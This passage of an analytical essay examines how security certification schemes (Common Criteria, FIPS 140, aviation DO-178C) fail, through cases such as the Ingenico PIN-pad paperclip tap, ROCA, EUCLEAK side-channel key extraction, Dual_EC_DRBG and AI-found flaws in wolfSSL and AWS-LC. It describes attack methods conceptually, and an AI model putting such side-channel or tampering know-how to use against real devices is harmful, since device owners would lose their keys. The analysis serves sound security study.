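Approved software still has ordinary bugs. In September 2026 the FAA was investigating a bug in some 737 MAX aircraft that could disengage the automated flight guidance during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that this was one of many bugs that had led US airlines to avoid an update to the flight management software. The airlines' caution is another protection that DO-178C doesn't provide.

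It seems reasonable to give the process substantial credit for preventing coding errors, but not to treat the accident record as a measurement of its effect. Even 28 million hours without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 9 million hours, a bound roughly a hundred times weaker than the target for catastrophic failures. The record is even weaker evidence about attacks. Few people are known to have tried to take over an airliner's flight controls through its software, so the absence of successful attacks may be no better evidence of security than Herley's fifteen years with a six-letter password.

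## Who does the evaluation and how it goes wrong

Under Common Criteria, the vendor usually hires the laboratory, but the buyer bears the loss if the laboratory misses a flaw. The laboratory's detailed report also stays private. Anderson and Fuloria use economics in *Certification and Evaluation* to explain why this arrangement tends to produce weak evaluations.

In George Akerlof's model of a used-car market, half the cars are worth $2,000 and half are "lemons" worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. If buyers offer the average of $1,500, owners of good cars won't sell, so most cars on the market are soon lemons and the price falls toward $1,000. A reliable inspection would solve the problem only if buyers could tell a good inspection from a poor one.

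Suppose a product has a 30% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the vendor can hire a strict laboratory or a lenient one. With invented detection rates, the earlier formula gives:

| Laboratory | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Chance that the vendor has to fix a flaw | Chance that a flaw remains after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 27% | 4% |
| Lenient | 30% | 9% | 23% |

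A vendor who only wants the certificate will prefer the lenient laboratory, because it is less likely to cause a delay. The buyer would prefer the strict one, but has no reason to pay more for its work because both laboratories issue the same certificate. Laboratories that compete for vendors therefore have a reason to become more lenient, which Anderson and Fuloria call a race to the bottom.

They also argue that certificates can attract dishonest companies. In 2006 the researcher Ben Edelman found that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random websites. If buying a seal is cheaper than behaving well, these companies have more reason to buy one. A Common Criteria evaluation takes far more work than a website seal, so this comparison is probably the weakest part of their case.

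Governments are supposed to discipline the laboratories, but governments have interests of their own. In the late 1990s the UK and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The UK government could have challenged the evaluation, but that would have undermined confidence in its own laboratories, so it let the French proposal through.

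The older US arrangement avoided the conflict of interest because government engineers did the evaluations. However, vendors needed a government sponsor, evaluations often took two to three years, and certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. Commercial laboratories were a response to these problems.

### The PIN-entry device and the paperclip

The best-known example in this debate is the Ingenico i3300, a PIN entry device used in British shops. During a payment, the card sent the device its details, including a copy of the data on its magnetic strip, and the device sent the card the unencrypted PIN to check. British banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not handle an encrypted PIN, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million cards. Anyone who recorded the exchange could therefore make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad or from some UK cash machines.

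In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) describe buying two of the devices online for under $20 each. Ingenico had put considerable effort into protecting them. Opening the case released a switch that set off an alarm, a fine mesh in the circuit board detected drilling, and a hard compound covered the processor. These measures protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well.

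But the back of the device had a compartment that users could open to add expansion cards. The circuit board behind it had holes one millimeter wide, so an attacker did not need to drill through the mesh. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a small hole in the compartment's plastic wall and touched the line that carried the card's data. The compartment also had room to hide a recorder. A transaction took up only about a kilobyte, so even a small memory could store thousands of them.

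Visa, which had approved the i3300, gave manufacturers four ways to meet its requirement. Either defeating the tamper detection had to cost over $25,000 per device, or adding a PIN-stealing bug had to cost that much, take more than ten hours, or be detectable. The i3300 met none of these conditions. In February 2008 the researchers repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC program *Newsnight*, with the shop owner's consent, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks on this model.

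APACS, the British banks' trade association, had also approved the device, based on a laboratory's report. It refused to name the laboratory or release the report. It denied that the evaluation was defective and argued that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. According to the researchers' summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, APACS would not revoke its approval.

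The i3300 never had a Common Criteria certificate, though writers, including Patel, often call it certified. A laboratory with a Common Criteria license had evaluated it for the banks, but no government body had reviewed the work. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the UK scheme, knew nothing about the device. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, explain that APACS carefully wrote "Common Criteria evaluated", while vendors claimed certification. GCHQ objected only to the word "certified".

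The case is therefore poor evidence that the full Common Criteria process fails, and it may support government review, which was the missing step. It is better evidence against private approval with secret reports. It also fits the incentive argument, because the people who lost money had no part in choosing the device or the laboratory. Merchants bought from a list that the banks had approved, and the banks often blamed customers for fraud. Murdoch and colleagues say that banks cited certification in these disputes but frequently withheld the reports, so customers couldn't get an expert to check them.

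But incentives may not be the whole explanation. Someone who had worked on a similar product told the researchers that its parts each met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told the designers how the parts fitted into the system's security. The requirement may also have been impossible to meet, in which case an honest laboratory would have had to fail every device on the market. The researchers thought a thin circuit hidden in the card slot could record the data on any such device, though they had not built such a circuit.

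The British scheme is now more open. UK Finance's *Scheme Description and Approvals List* (2024) requires devices to undergo a Common Criteria evaluation under Common.SECC, a shared payment-industry scheme, and to be reassessed at least every six years. UK Finance publishes a list of approved devices and warns that an approval is "not a guarantee of security" and is valid only on the day of the evaluation. The list gives approval years but doesn't identify the evaluation laboratories.

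### Failures inside the evaluation

Patel describes nine kinds of failure from the evaluator's side. Seven of them form five groups that an outsider can look for in public documents:

| Failure | What happens | Where an outsider can look |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | The vendor leaves out parts that customers rely on, or includes parts it can't document | Compare the boundary with the vendor's advertising, and check the security target's revision history |
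| Claims the product doesn't meet | The product lacks a feature that the security target or profile requires | Look for amended security targets, and for NIAP "technical decisions" that reinterpret or change a requirement |
| Thin testing | Evaluators test a function less thoroughly because the product makes it hard to test | Read the profile's published tests for functions where the product must start a connection or react to its own failure |
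| Bounded vulnerability search | Evaluators look mainly for known flaws and consider a weak attacker | Check the AVA_VAN grade, the date of the search and whether the documents list third-party components |
| Guidance nobody follows | Customers never reach the evaluated configuration | Compare the Common Criteria supplement with the ordinary manual |

These signs are reasons to ask the vendor questions, but none of them proves that an evaluation was poor. An amended security target, for example, may mean that the laboratory caught a false claim and made the vendor correct it.

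The boundary of what will be evaluated is often badly drawn before the evaluation starts, because a marketing department wants to certify as much as possible or a consultant wants the smallest claim that will pass. The IBM 4758, a device that protected banks' keys, shows the risk of a narrow boundary. It had the highest FIPS 140 level, but the validation did not cover the banking software that ran on it. Researchers extracted keys through that software without touching the tamper-proof hardware. Anderson and Fuloria report that most of IBM's customers had not known the software was excluded.

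A vendor can make false claims without meaning to. It may copy a security target from an older product, or write it from a specification sheet instead of from the version it sends to the laboratory. In Patel's example, the security target lists twelve sets of encryption algorithms, but the device offers only nine when the evaluator connects to it. A buyer with a test device can run the same check. Vendors also often take their cryptography from another company and claim more than they have checked. A buyer can look for this by checking whether the algorithm certificates match the product's processor, key sizes and software version.

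Thin testing is harder to detect. If the product acts as a server, the evaluator connects to it from a laboratory computer and controls every detail of the connection. A client has to start the connection itself and may give the evaluator little control over how it does so. Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device. Other tests require a failure that nobody can cause from outside, such as a broken source of random numbers, so the laboratory may test a modified version instead of the one customers buy. All these results count equally toward the certificate.

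Evaluators also test requirements mostly one at a time. A product with 20 on/off settings has 190 pairs of settings that might interact, and the prescribed tests may cover none of them. The vulnerability search could find such a problem, but under US profiles evaluators usually search public sources and test whether a basic attacker could exploit what they find. To do this, they need the names of the product's components. If the vendor doesn't disclose an outdated encryption library, the evaluator can't look up its known flaws.

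The guidance can be inadequate even when every test was sound. Vendors often put the instructions for the evaluated configuration in a separate supplement, and an administrator can run the product for years without learning that it exists. Even evaluators sometimes get lost in these instructions and have to reset the device to factory settings. A setting may also disappear at the next restart if the instructions omit how to save it. Patel recommends a command that reports whether the device is in the evaluated configuration, which seems an easy improvement.

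Patel's other two kinds of failure are weak evidence for a verdict and drift after certification, as the product and its settings change.

The study can't show how common these problems are, because Patel worked at one laboratory under the US scheme between 2019 and 2021 and gives no frequencies. Patel also can't give examples from that work because of client confidentiality. Public documents support the points about boundaries and vulnerability searches fairly well, but the accounts of thin testing and poor guidance rest largely on Patel's own experience. Patel had the least direct experience with vulnerability analysis.

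### Why a correct refusal is hard to prove

Many security requirements are prohibitions, so evaluators spend much of their time trying forbidden actions and checking that the product refuses them. These refusals are harder to document than successful connections, which evaluators can easily prove with a recording of the network traffic.

Suppose an evaluator enters a wrong password over SSH, an encrypted protocol for controlling computers remotely. The recording shows encrypted traffic and then a closed connection, but not why the connection closed. The evaluator's screen doesn't display the password either, so a reviewer has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes to know that a wrong password caused the failure.

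The product also has to refuse for the right reason. A device might be required to reject any digital certificate that its issuer has revoked. If the evaluator's revoked test certificate uses a type of key that the device doesn't support, the device will reject it even if it never checks for revocation. Such a device would appear to pass the test, but an attacker with a revoked certificate and a supported type of key would get in.

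A pair of tests gives better evidence. The evaluator first presents a valid certificate, which the device should accept, and then one that differs only in that the issuer has revoked it. If the device refuses only the second, explanations other than the revocation are much less likely. Patel also wants products to log the reason for each refusal. That would help, although the log comes from the product under test. Evidence that an AI system produced about its own work would have the same weakness.

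### Which safeguards answer the incentive argument

Defenders of the present system point first to accreditation, which requires a laboratory to show that it is competent and follows proper procedures. Accreditation bodies do punish laboratories. UKAS, the UK body, suspended three testing laboratories and withdrew accreditation from one between April and June 2026, according to its *Sanctions* page, and its *Organisations under sanction* (2026) publishes names. But these figures cover every kind of testing, from construction materials to electronics, so they are weak evidence about security laboratories.

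Anderson and Fuloria knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had lost its license, and Murdoch and colleagues knew of none in 2012. GCHQ replied to the researchers that revocation was a last resort, and that its absence could equally mean milder measures were working. The absence is consistent with both that explanation and weak enforcement. Outsiders may also fail to recognize a forced departure, because *15 C.F.R. § 285.13* allows a US laboratory facing revocation to end its accreditation voluntarily and apply again later. Accreditation sets a minimum standard and doesn't give a laboratory a reason to search harder than that standard requires.

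Scheme review is a stronger answer, because the reviewers don't depend on the vendor for their next contract. They can reject a badly drawn boundary or a verdict without enough evidence. But they are unlikely to discover an attack that nobody tried by reading the laboratory's report. The quality of review may also vary between countries. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, complain that the international recognition arrangement doesn't prescribe monitoring or audits. GCHQ said that schemes regularly assess one another, as EUCC now requires at its "high" level.

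Reputation should also matter to laboratories, since they want repeat business, but their repeat customers are vendors, who may value speed more than thoroughness. Murdoch and colleagues report that strict laboratories complained of losing work. A careless laboratory also delays vendors, though, if reviewers keep sending its reports back. Laboratories therefore have a reason to write reports that satisfy the reviewers, which is only partly the same as finding flaws. Reputation would work better if buyers tracked which laboratories had passed products with serious flaws. Buyers could do this for Common Criteria, whose certification reports usually name the laboratory, but APACS's secrecy made it impossible.

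Published test activities are the best answer to the incentive problem, but only for ordinary features. When a profile specifies each step and the expected result, a laboratory has less room to be lenient, and anyone with the product can repeat many of the tests. The problem is most serious in the search for unknown vulnerabilities, which has no such list of steps and depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. It also affects the choice of boundary when no profile limits what the vendor can leave out. Kaluvuri and colleagues found that on average only 14% of certified products conformed to a profile, although their data predates the US move to exact conformance.

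If buyers rather than vendors paid the laboratory, they could demand a wider boundary and a longer search, but client functions would still be hard to test and refusals hard to document. The critics have not measured whether laboratories find fewer flaws when vendors pay them. Their argument rests on economic theory and a handful of cases, which are enough to justify suspicion but not to estimate the size of the effect.

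Anderson and Fuloria would give control of evaluations to buyers who are liable for failures and know their systems well, such as the operators of power plants. Shoppers and small merchants can't organize an evaluation. For equipment that the public has to rely on, Drimer and colleagues propose a reward of $10,000 for finding a vulnerability in a product evaluated at EAL3, and $100,000 at EAL4. The certification body would pay, so it would lose money whenever it tolerated a careless laboratory. This directly rewards finding flaws, which none of the existing safeguards does. However, the body would also save money by rejecting valid claims, so somebody else would have to judge the claims.

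## Flaws later found in certified products

Researchers have found serious flaws in products that held Common Criteria certificates, FIPS 140 validations or both. These flaws got through certification in different ways, so different measures might have stopped them. For example, a longer search might catch a coding mistake, but it would not find a flaw outside the boundary of the evaluation.

| How the flaw got past the scheme | Cases | What might have stopped it |
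|---|---|---|
| Evaluators examined the faulty function and missed the flaw | ROCA, EUCLEAK, TPM-Fail, Minerva, a 2026 flaw in wolfSSL | A better search |
| The flaw was outside the boundary | Encrypted USB drives in 2010, U-Boot in 2026 | A wider boundary |
| The requirement was unsound | Dual_EC_DRBG | A better standard |
| A requirement helped create the flaw | YubiKey FIPS series in 2019 | Checking what the requirement adds to the product |

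Researchers choose which products to attack, so these cases can't show how common such flaws are.

### ROCA: weak keys from Infineon chips

Infineon, a German manufacturer, makes security chips for identity cards, login keys and computers. Many of these chips can create keys for RSA, a widely used form of public-key cryptography. An RSA key starts with two large secret primes, p and q. The public key contains their product, N, and anyone who can split N into p and q can calculate the private key.

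Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library used a shortcut. It tried only numbers of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a fixed product of many small primes, and the chip generated k and a at random. None of those small primes can divide such a number, so the chip had fewer candidates to reject. However, the shortcut left only about 300 random bits in each 1,024-bit prime. Nobody can guess 300 bits, but the structure allowed researchers to find p from the public key with a known mathematical method.

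Anyone could detect the pattern from the public keys. Because M is a multiple of 11, dividing one of these primes by 11 always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10, and the same is true of N. With a sound generator, N could leave any remainder from 1 to 10. The chance that ten sound keys would all leave 1 or 10 is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. A tester who thought to check these remainders could have found the problem in minutes with ten keys. Comparing the code with the design would not have revealed the flaw, because the code did what Infineon intended.

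A team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found the flaw by studying keys the chips had produced, and published it in 2017. The library had been in chips since at least 2012, according to 808bits, in devices with FIPS 140-2 validations and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards and let holders switch to another type of key.

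ROCA affected chips in Infineon's SLE78 family, but the family continued to receive certificates. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), a study of a later flaw in these chips, lists German certificates for the family from 2010 to 2024.

The cost of an attack is the best defense, but it seems a weak one for a national identity card, whose digital signature can be legally binding. In 2017 the researchers estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key would take at most $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing, so few people's keys were worth attacking. But a 1,024-bit key would have cost less than $100 to break. The attacker also needed only the public key, so keeping the card in a safe was no protection.

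### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

The SLE78 also signs messages with ECDSA, the method the Titan security key uses. Each signature requires k⁻¹, the inverse of the secret number k. Multiplying k by its inverse gives 1 modulo a public constant. Infineon's library calculated the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions with remainders.

The number of divisions depends on the input. Finding the inverse of 44 modulo 89 takes two divisions, but finding the inverse of 55 takes nine. The time the chip took for each division also varied with the numbers involved. Someone who recorded the chip's electromagnetic radiation could therefore time the divisions and work out the input.

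As a precaution, Infineon's chip first multiplied k by a random 32-bit number, called a mask, so the measurements revealed the product instead of k. But a 32-bit mask has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can try them all to find k and then calculate the private key from it. Infineon corrected this by making the mask as long as k, which gives about 2^256 possibilities.

Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. The chips and the vulnerable code had gone through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. The evaluations of TPMs, the chips that protect a computer's keys and startup, were at AVA_VAN.4, and the rest were at AVA_VAN.5.

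The 80 evaluations can't have been independent searches of any quality. If each had had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it is 0.95^80, or less than 2%. Even at 1% each, the chance that at least one would find it would have been over half. More likely, many evaluations relied on earlier results for the same code, or the evaluators shared a belief that it was safe. There is some evidence for a shared belief in a 2020 paper Roche quotes, where other researchers wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this algorithm was considered safe against such measurements.

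Turning the leak into an attack was also hard. Roche noticed the varying times in early 2022, on a smartcard that had a similar chip and let him choose the key. His first attack did not work, and he closed the project in the summer of 2023. He reopened it in early 2024 and by April had extracted a key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a device for logging in to websites. An evaluator with three months might have given up too. However, Roche had to reconstruct the algorithm from radiation, while evaluators could read the source code, where the short mask should have been easy to see.

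Roche told Infineon about the flaw in April 2024 and published it in September. Infineon had a working fix by July. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which had certified most of the chips, then issued three certificates for TPMs with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. In a conference talk, also called *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) listed corrected library versions for the newer chip families but none for the oldest, which includes the YubiKey's chip.

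Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had switched to its own cryptographic library in May 2024. That protected new devices, but customers can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so older ones remain vulnerable. 808bits notes that the vulnerable devices include models in the YubiKey 5 FIPS Series.

### How far the physical-access defense goes

An EUCLEAK attacker must get hold of the device, open it and record it for a few minutes, and must repair the case to return it unnoticed. The attacker has to make a separate recording for each account and may also need the victim's password. Roche therefore says it is still safer to log in with a vulnerable YubiKey than without any such device. This is good advice, because most people are much more likely to encounter a fake login page than someone who can steal their key and carry out this attack.

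The cost of the equipment is a weaker defense. The basic setup cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey, Roche used another oscilloscope that cost about €30,000, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks with equipment it made in its own laboratory. NCC Group had Roche's paper to follow, and ENISA's rating method assumes that an attacker will have it too.

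Neither point does much to defend the AVA_VAN.5 certificates, which are supposed to cover skilled attackers who have the chip on a laboratory bench. EUCLEAK has no official rating here, but scoring it as the Titan researchers scored their attack gives the following:

| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time: more than four months to find, just over a day to repeat | 6 | 4 |
| Expertise: experts in several fields to find, one expert to repeat | 7 | 4 |
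| Specialized equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 12 |

At 28 points, an attacker with high attack potential could carry out the attack, so a chip vulnerable to it should fail AVA_VAN.5. If all the equipment counts as standard, the total is 24 and the chip should also fail AVA_VAN.4. The certificates were wrong about the threat they were supposed to cover, although most owners of these devices had little to fear from the attack.

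Two related flaws were easier to exploit because software could measure signing time without a probe. Moghimi and colleagues reported in TPM-Fail (2019) that signing was faster when k began with zeros. They found this in a TPM from STMicroelectronics, which had a Common Criteria certificate and a FIPS 140-2 validation, and in Intel's firmware TPM, which had a FIPS 140-2 validation. In one test they recovered a key from the Intel TPM over a network in about five hours. Both companies issued corrected firmware.

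Minerva, from the same year, was a similar flaw in the Athena IDProtect smartcard, which had also been certified under both schemes. Researchers, again at Masaryk University, found the flaw and recovered the private key by timing the card as it produced several thousand signatures. An attacker had to be able to make the card sign messages but did not have to physically open it.

### What AI systems found in validated cryptography

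In 2026 AI systems found flaws of this kind in code that vendors had validated or were about to validate. The clearest case is wolfSSL, a library for secure connections whose cryptographic core, wolfCrypt, has several FIPS 140 validations. wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt FIPS 140-3 Certificate #5041 Now Validated* dates one of them to July 18, 2025.

In April 2026 wolfSSL fixed a flaw in how it checked digital signatures, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. A signature covers only the message's fingerprint, or hash. According to the release notes, reproduced by Openwall (2026), wolfSSL accepted fingerprints shorter than the US signature standard allows. Short fingerprints are dangerous because different messages are more likely to share one. A 32-bit fingerprint has only about 4.3 billion possible values, compared with 2^256 for a 256-bit one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports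 that the model wrote an exploit that could forge the certificate of a bank's website.

FIPS 140 laboratories test signature checking, so this flaw belongs with ROCA and EUCLEAK. The tests probably missed it because they normally give the module a message and let it calculate a fingerprint of the proper length. To find the flaw, a tester would have had to supply a fingerprint that was too short and check that the module rejected it.

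The validation did not change. Most customers only had to update wolfSSL. But wolfSSL's *Guidance for FIPS Customers* warns that a program using a FIPS build may remain exposed if it calls the signature check directly. The program's developers can fix this by testing the length before every call. The test is in their own code, outside the module, so adding it doesn't affect the certification. A buyer therefore has to ask each program's maker whether they have added it.

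Mythos Preview's findings in wolfSSL led to eight entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. wolfSSL acknowledges that its automated tests, outside reviewers and other AI models had missed these flaws, although it was spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with those models. This is useful evidence about the earlier formula because a new search found flaws that several previous searches had missed.

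One of the eight was an overflow like the Boeing 787's. It affected CMAC, a method for detecting changes to a message. The code used a 32-bit counter to track how many bytes it had processed, and treated a count of zero as the start of a message. After 4 GiB (2^32 bytes), the counter returned to zero, so the code discarded everything it had processed. An attacker could replace the first 4 GiB of a longer message without changing its CMAC.

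The large-data tests in FIPS 140 check hash functions for this kind of overflow, and a similar test of CMAC would have exposed it. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZZY4987K*, the public record of the flaw, describes a finding made by reading the code, which nobody had yet reproduced by running it. It is also unclear whether wolfCrypt's validated versions contain the mistake, so this is only a possible example of a flaw that a laboratory missed.

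Amazon's library AWS-LC had the timing flaw described earlier, in which a module stops checking an authentication tag at the first wrong byte. An AI analyzer from the security company AISLE found the flaw in the library's code for AES-CCM, a method that encrypts and authenticates data together. *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack*, by Rogers, places the mistake in a directory named "fipsmodule". The corrected code compares every byte each time.

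AWS (2026) disclosed the flaw on March 2 and said it affected AWS-LC-FIPS versions from 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.2.0. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows the AWS-LC 3 module still under government review in April, and atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* lists it with the date June 3. The AI system therefore found the flaw before the validation was complete. A validation of 3.0.0 would still cover code with the flaw, so a buyer should check the version on the certificate.

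Rogers reported 13 problems in AWS-LC and a related Amazon library. Several others were also in the "fipsmodule" directory, including one that could write beyond the end of a buffer and one that could crash a program by dividing by zero. Amazon corrected these but classified them as ordinary bugs.

A flaw in a library with a validated module is not always evidence against the scheme. In January 2026, OpenSSL announced 12 vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had found, but OpenSSL's validated module is a separate component, so a flaw elsewhere in the library may not affect it.

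Some of these flaws matter only in unusual conditions, such as messages larger than 4 GiB or attackers who can time responses very precisely. Amazon reported no effect on its own cloud services. The need for such conditions reduces the danger to users, but ordinary tests rarely cover them. A model that reads the source code can look for them directly.

### Encrypted USB drives and the password program

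In January 2010 the German company SySS published a flaw in encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim. The drives had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 validation and encrypted files with 256-bit AES. To unlock one, the owner typed a password into a program on a Windows computer. The program checked the password and then sent the drive an unlocking message.

The message was the same whatever the password was, so someone who found a lost drive could send it that message and read the files without guessing the password or breaking AES. Kingston recalled the affected drives, and SanDisk and Verbatim released updates.

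According to NIST's initial analysis, the flaw was in the software that authorized decryption, which ran on the computer, outside the validated module. If that is correct, the validations were accurate, because they did not cover that software. Likewise, the IBM 4758's validation did not cover its banking software.

That defense is only partly convincing. Level 2 requires users to log in to a role before operating the module, but these drives accepted a message that contained no information about who had logged in. A reviewer might reasonably have asked what the module was authenticating. The boundary also separated two parts that customers always used together. Customers bought the encrypted drives to keep thieves from reading them, and the validation was poor evidence that the drives would do this.

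AISLE's work on AWS-LC includes a recent example of a flaw apparently outside the boundary. When several people had signed a document, the library checked only whether the last signer was trustworthy, because a programmer had put the check after a loop instead of inside it. The file containing this code was not in the "fipsmodule" directory, and AWS lists no FIPS version as affected. A program could therefore have used validated cryptography and still accepted a signature from an untrusted person.

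### Unfit to Boot: the code that runs first

U-Boot is a small program that starts devices such as routers, cameras and the management chips in servers. It loads the operating system from a package after checking the package's digital signature. *Unfit to Boot* (Ivanov, 2026), written for the firmware security company Binarly, describes six flaws in this process.

U-Boot has to read parts of the package to find the signature and the data it covers. An attacker can therefore use a malformed package to trigger a flaw before U-Boot finishes checking the signature. In two of the six flaws, a failed name lookup in the package returns an empty address and a negative length. U-Boot uses these values without checking them and can overwrite its own memory. Under the right conditions, it then runs the attacker's code. The other four flaws only crash U-Boot.

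The Hacker News (2026) reports that most of the faulty code had been in U-Boot since 2013, through more than 50 stable releases. The project accepted fixes in June 2026, too late for the July release, so they had to wait for the one due in October. Manufacturers also have to add the fixes to their own copies of U-Boot and send updates to customers.

Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, whose author advises Binarly, makes the connection to FIPS 140. Vendors disclose that several validated modules use U-Boot, and in some of them it helps check that nobody has altered the firmware. One security policy lists it as "CNN35XX-UBOOT-4.03-03", which is the vendor's own numbering, so a buyer can't tell which original version it came from or which corrections the vendor has added.

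This is evidence that validated modules depend on U-Boot, but not that an attacker can break one of them. A vendor may have left out the vulnerable feature, or the product may never accept a package from outside. There is no reason to change the certificates until somebody shows that an attack works on a validated module. A buyer can ask the vendor whether anyone has examined the released firmware, since comparing version numbers won't show whether it can be attacked.

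Exploiting the flaws is also difficult because the attacker must first get a malicious package to the device. Binarly's *Stack buffer underflow in U-Boot* rates one of the two worst flaws as medium, 6.8 out of 10, assuming the attacker has physical access. But the same researcher had shown earlier that someone with remote access to the management interface of certain Supermicro servers could install a malicious image through the normal update process. Physical access may therefore be unnecessary on some devices.

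The boundary is a weaker excuse here than it was for the USB drives. If a module relies on U-Boot to confirm that its code is genuine, the rest of the validation depends on U-Boot working correctly, because an attacker who controls U-Boot can replace the code that the laboratory tested.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: correct code for an unsound standard

Dual_EC_DRBG was a NIST-approved method for generating random numbers. It used two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. In each round, it took its output from s × Q and the next value of s from s × P.

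If P and Q have no known relationship, the output shouldn't reveal the next secret number. But suppose somebody knows a number e for which P = e × Q. They can multiply the output point by e:

e × (s × Q) = s × (e × Q) = s × P

This gives them the next secret number and therefore all later output. The generator dropped 16 bits from each output, so they would first have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Calculating e from P and Q is practically impossible, but whoever created the points could have chosen e first.

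In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly pointed out that whoever chose the elliptic-curve points in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardized by NIST, could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. The points came from the US National Security Agency. Documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion of a backdoor in 2013, and NIST dropped the generator the next year. Nobody has publicly shown that the agency kept such a number. 808bits dates the episode from 2004 to 2014, although NIST's final standard appeared only in 2006.

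For most of that time, RSA's BSAFE library used the method by default and had a FIPS 140 validation. Even a laboratory that could detect every departure from the standard would have passed the library, because there were none to detect. A developer could have avoided the suspected backdoor by choosing new points, but the standard required the published ones for FIPS 140 validation, which made complying riskier than choosing new points.

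In the scheme's defense, the certificates were accurate. 808bits agrees that the algorithm was approved and the implementations were correct. FIPS 140 laboratories do not judge the algorithms, nor should each laboratory decide for itself which algorithms to trust. Buyers could also have chosen other generators in the same NIST standard that did not have this weakness.

This clears the laboratories but not the whole system, since NIST was responsible for both the standard and the US side of the validation program. NIST removed the method seven years after the public warning. In aviation, the TCAS II standard and the requirements for MCAS are similar cases. A mistake in a standard can spread further than a coding error because every product that follows the standard will have the same flaw.

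### The YubiKey FIPS series: random numbers left over from a test

In the YubiKey FIPS series with firmware versions 4.4.2 and 4.4.4, data from the self-tests that FIPS 140 requires remained in the buffer meant for random numbers. The first operations after someone plugged in the device used some of this predictable data.

According to 808bits, up to 80 of the 256 bits of the secret number k in an ECDSA signature could be predictable. Four such signatures would contain 320 known bits, more than the 256 bits of the private key. In principle, that can be enough to calculate the key. The ordinary YubiKey did not have the flaw, so the validated model was less secure in this respect than the unvalidated one.

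Testing the signatures would not have revealed the problem, because a signature made with a predictable k is still valid. An assessment of the device's noise source could also have missed it, since the source may have worked correctly while the program read old data from memory. A tester would have had to examine the values of k immediately after startup.

Yubico discovered the flaw itself in March 2019 and replaced the affected devices. Replacements could ship only once NIST had approved the corrected firmware.

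808bits's claim that the FIPS requirements caused the flaw seems slightly too strong. The standard required a self-test, but it did not require Yubico to leave the results in the buffer, and other vendors met the same requirement without this mistake. Self-tests can also stop a damaged chip from producing bad signatures. Yubico knew of no attacks, and the problem disappeared once the device had used up the predictable data.

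Still, the ordinary YubiKey shows that the flaw was avoidable. Each new requirement can add code to a product, and that code may have its own flaws. A requirement improves security only if it prevents more harm than the added code causes, and FIPS 140 validation measures neither.

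## Whether higher certification levels go with fewer flaws

Testing whether a higher certification level makes serious flaws rarer requires data on every certified product, not just individual cases. Janovsky and colleagues came closest with sec-certs, a program that collects the public Common Criteria documents and links products to the US National Vulnerability Database. They covered 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones. Products with a higher EAL had less severe recorded flaws on average, but not noticeably fewer of them. It is much less clear that certification caused the difference in severity.

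### Matching products to recorded flaws

The database lists affected products under standard names, each with a vendor, a product and a version. sec-certs compares these names with certificate titles. For a match, the vendor must be the same, the versions compatible and the wording similar enough. A certificate for version 5.1.2 can match an entry for version 5.1, because a flaw in 5.1 probably affects 5.1.2 too.

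The program found a match for 684 certificates. Two of the researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and judged 89% correct. According to the project's documentation, sec-certs' *Understanding automated analysis (heuristics)*, the team hasn't measured how many matches the program missed.

Of the 684 certificates, 362 had at least one recorded vulnerability. The most common kinds were buffer overflows, poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information, much as in open-source software. Developers of certified products apparently make the usual mistakes, though this comparison doesn't show how often.

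About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification and 41% before it. The 59% can't be used as a failure rate for laboratories, because sec-certs can't determine whether a flaw was inside the target of evaluation. For example, one network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect a device to its local network. A flaw that needs such a connection would still count against the camera, although the laboratory had no reason to look for it. Janovsky and colleagues defend counting such flaws because buyers generally expect a certificate to cover the whole product. That seems fair for judging the product buyers get, but not how much laboratories missed.

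The 41% figure doesn't show that laboratories passed products with known flaws, because the program could count a flaw in version 5.1 against version 5.1.2 even if 5.1.2 had repaired it.

### Seven percent or 53 percent

The share of certified products with a recorded flaw depends heavily on the denominator:

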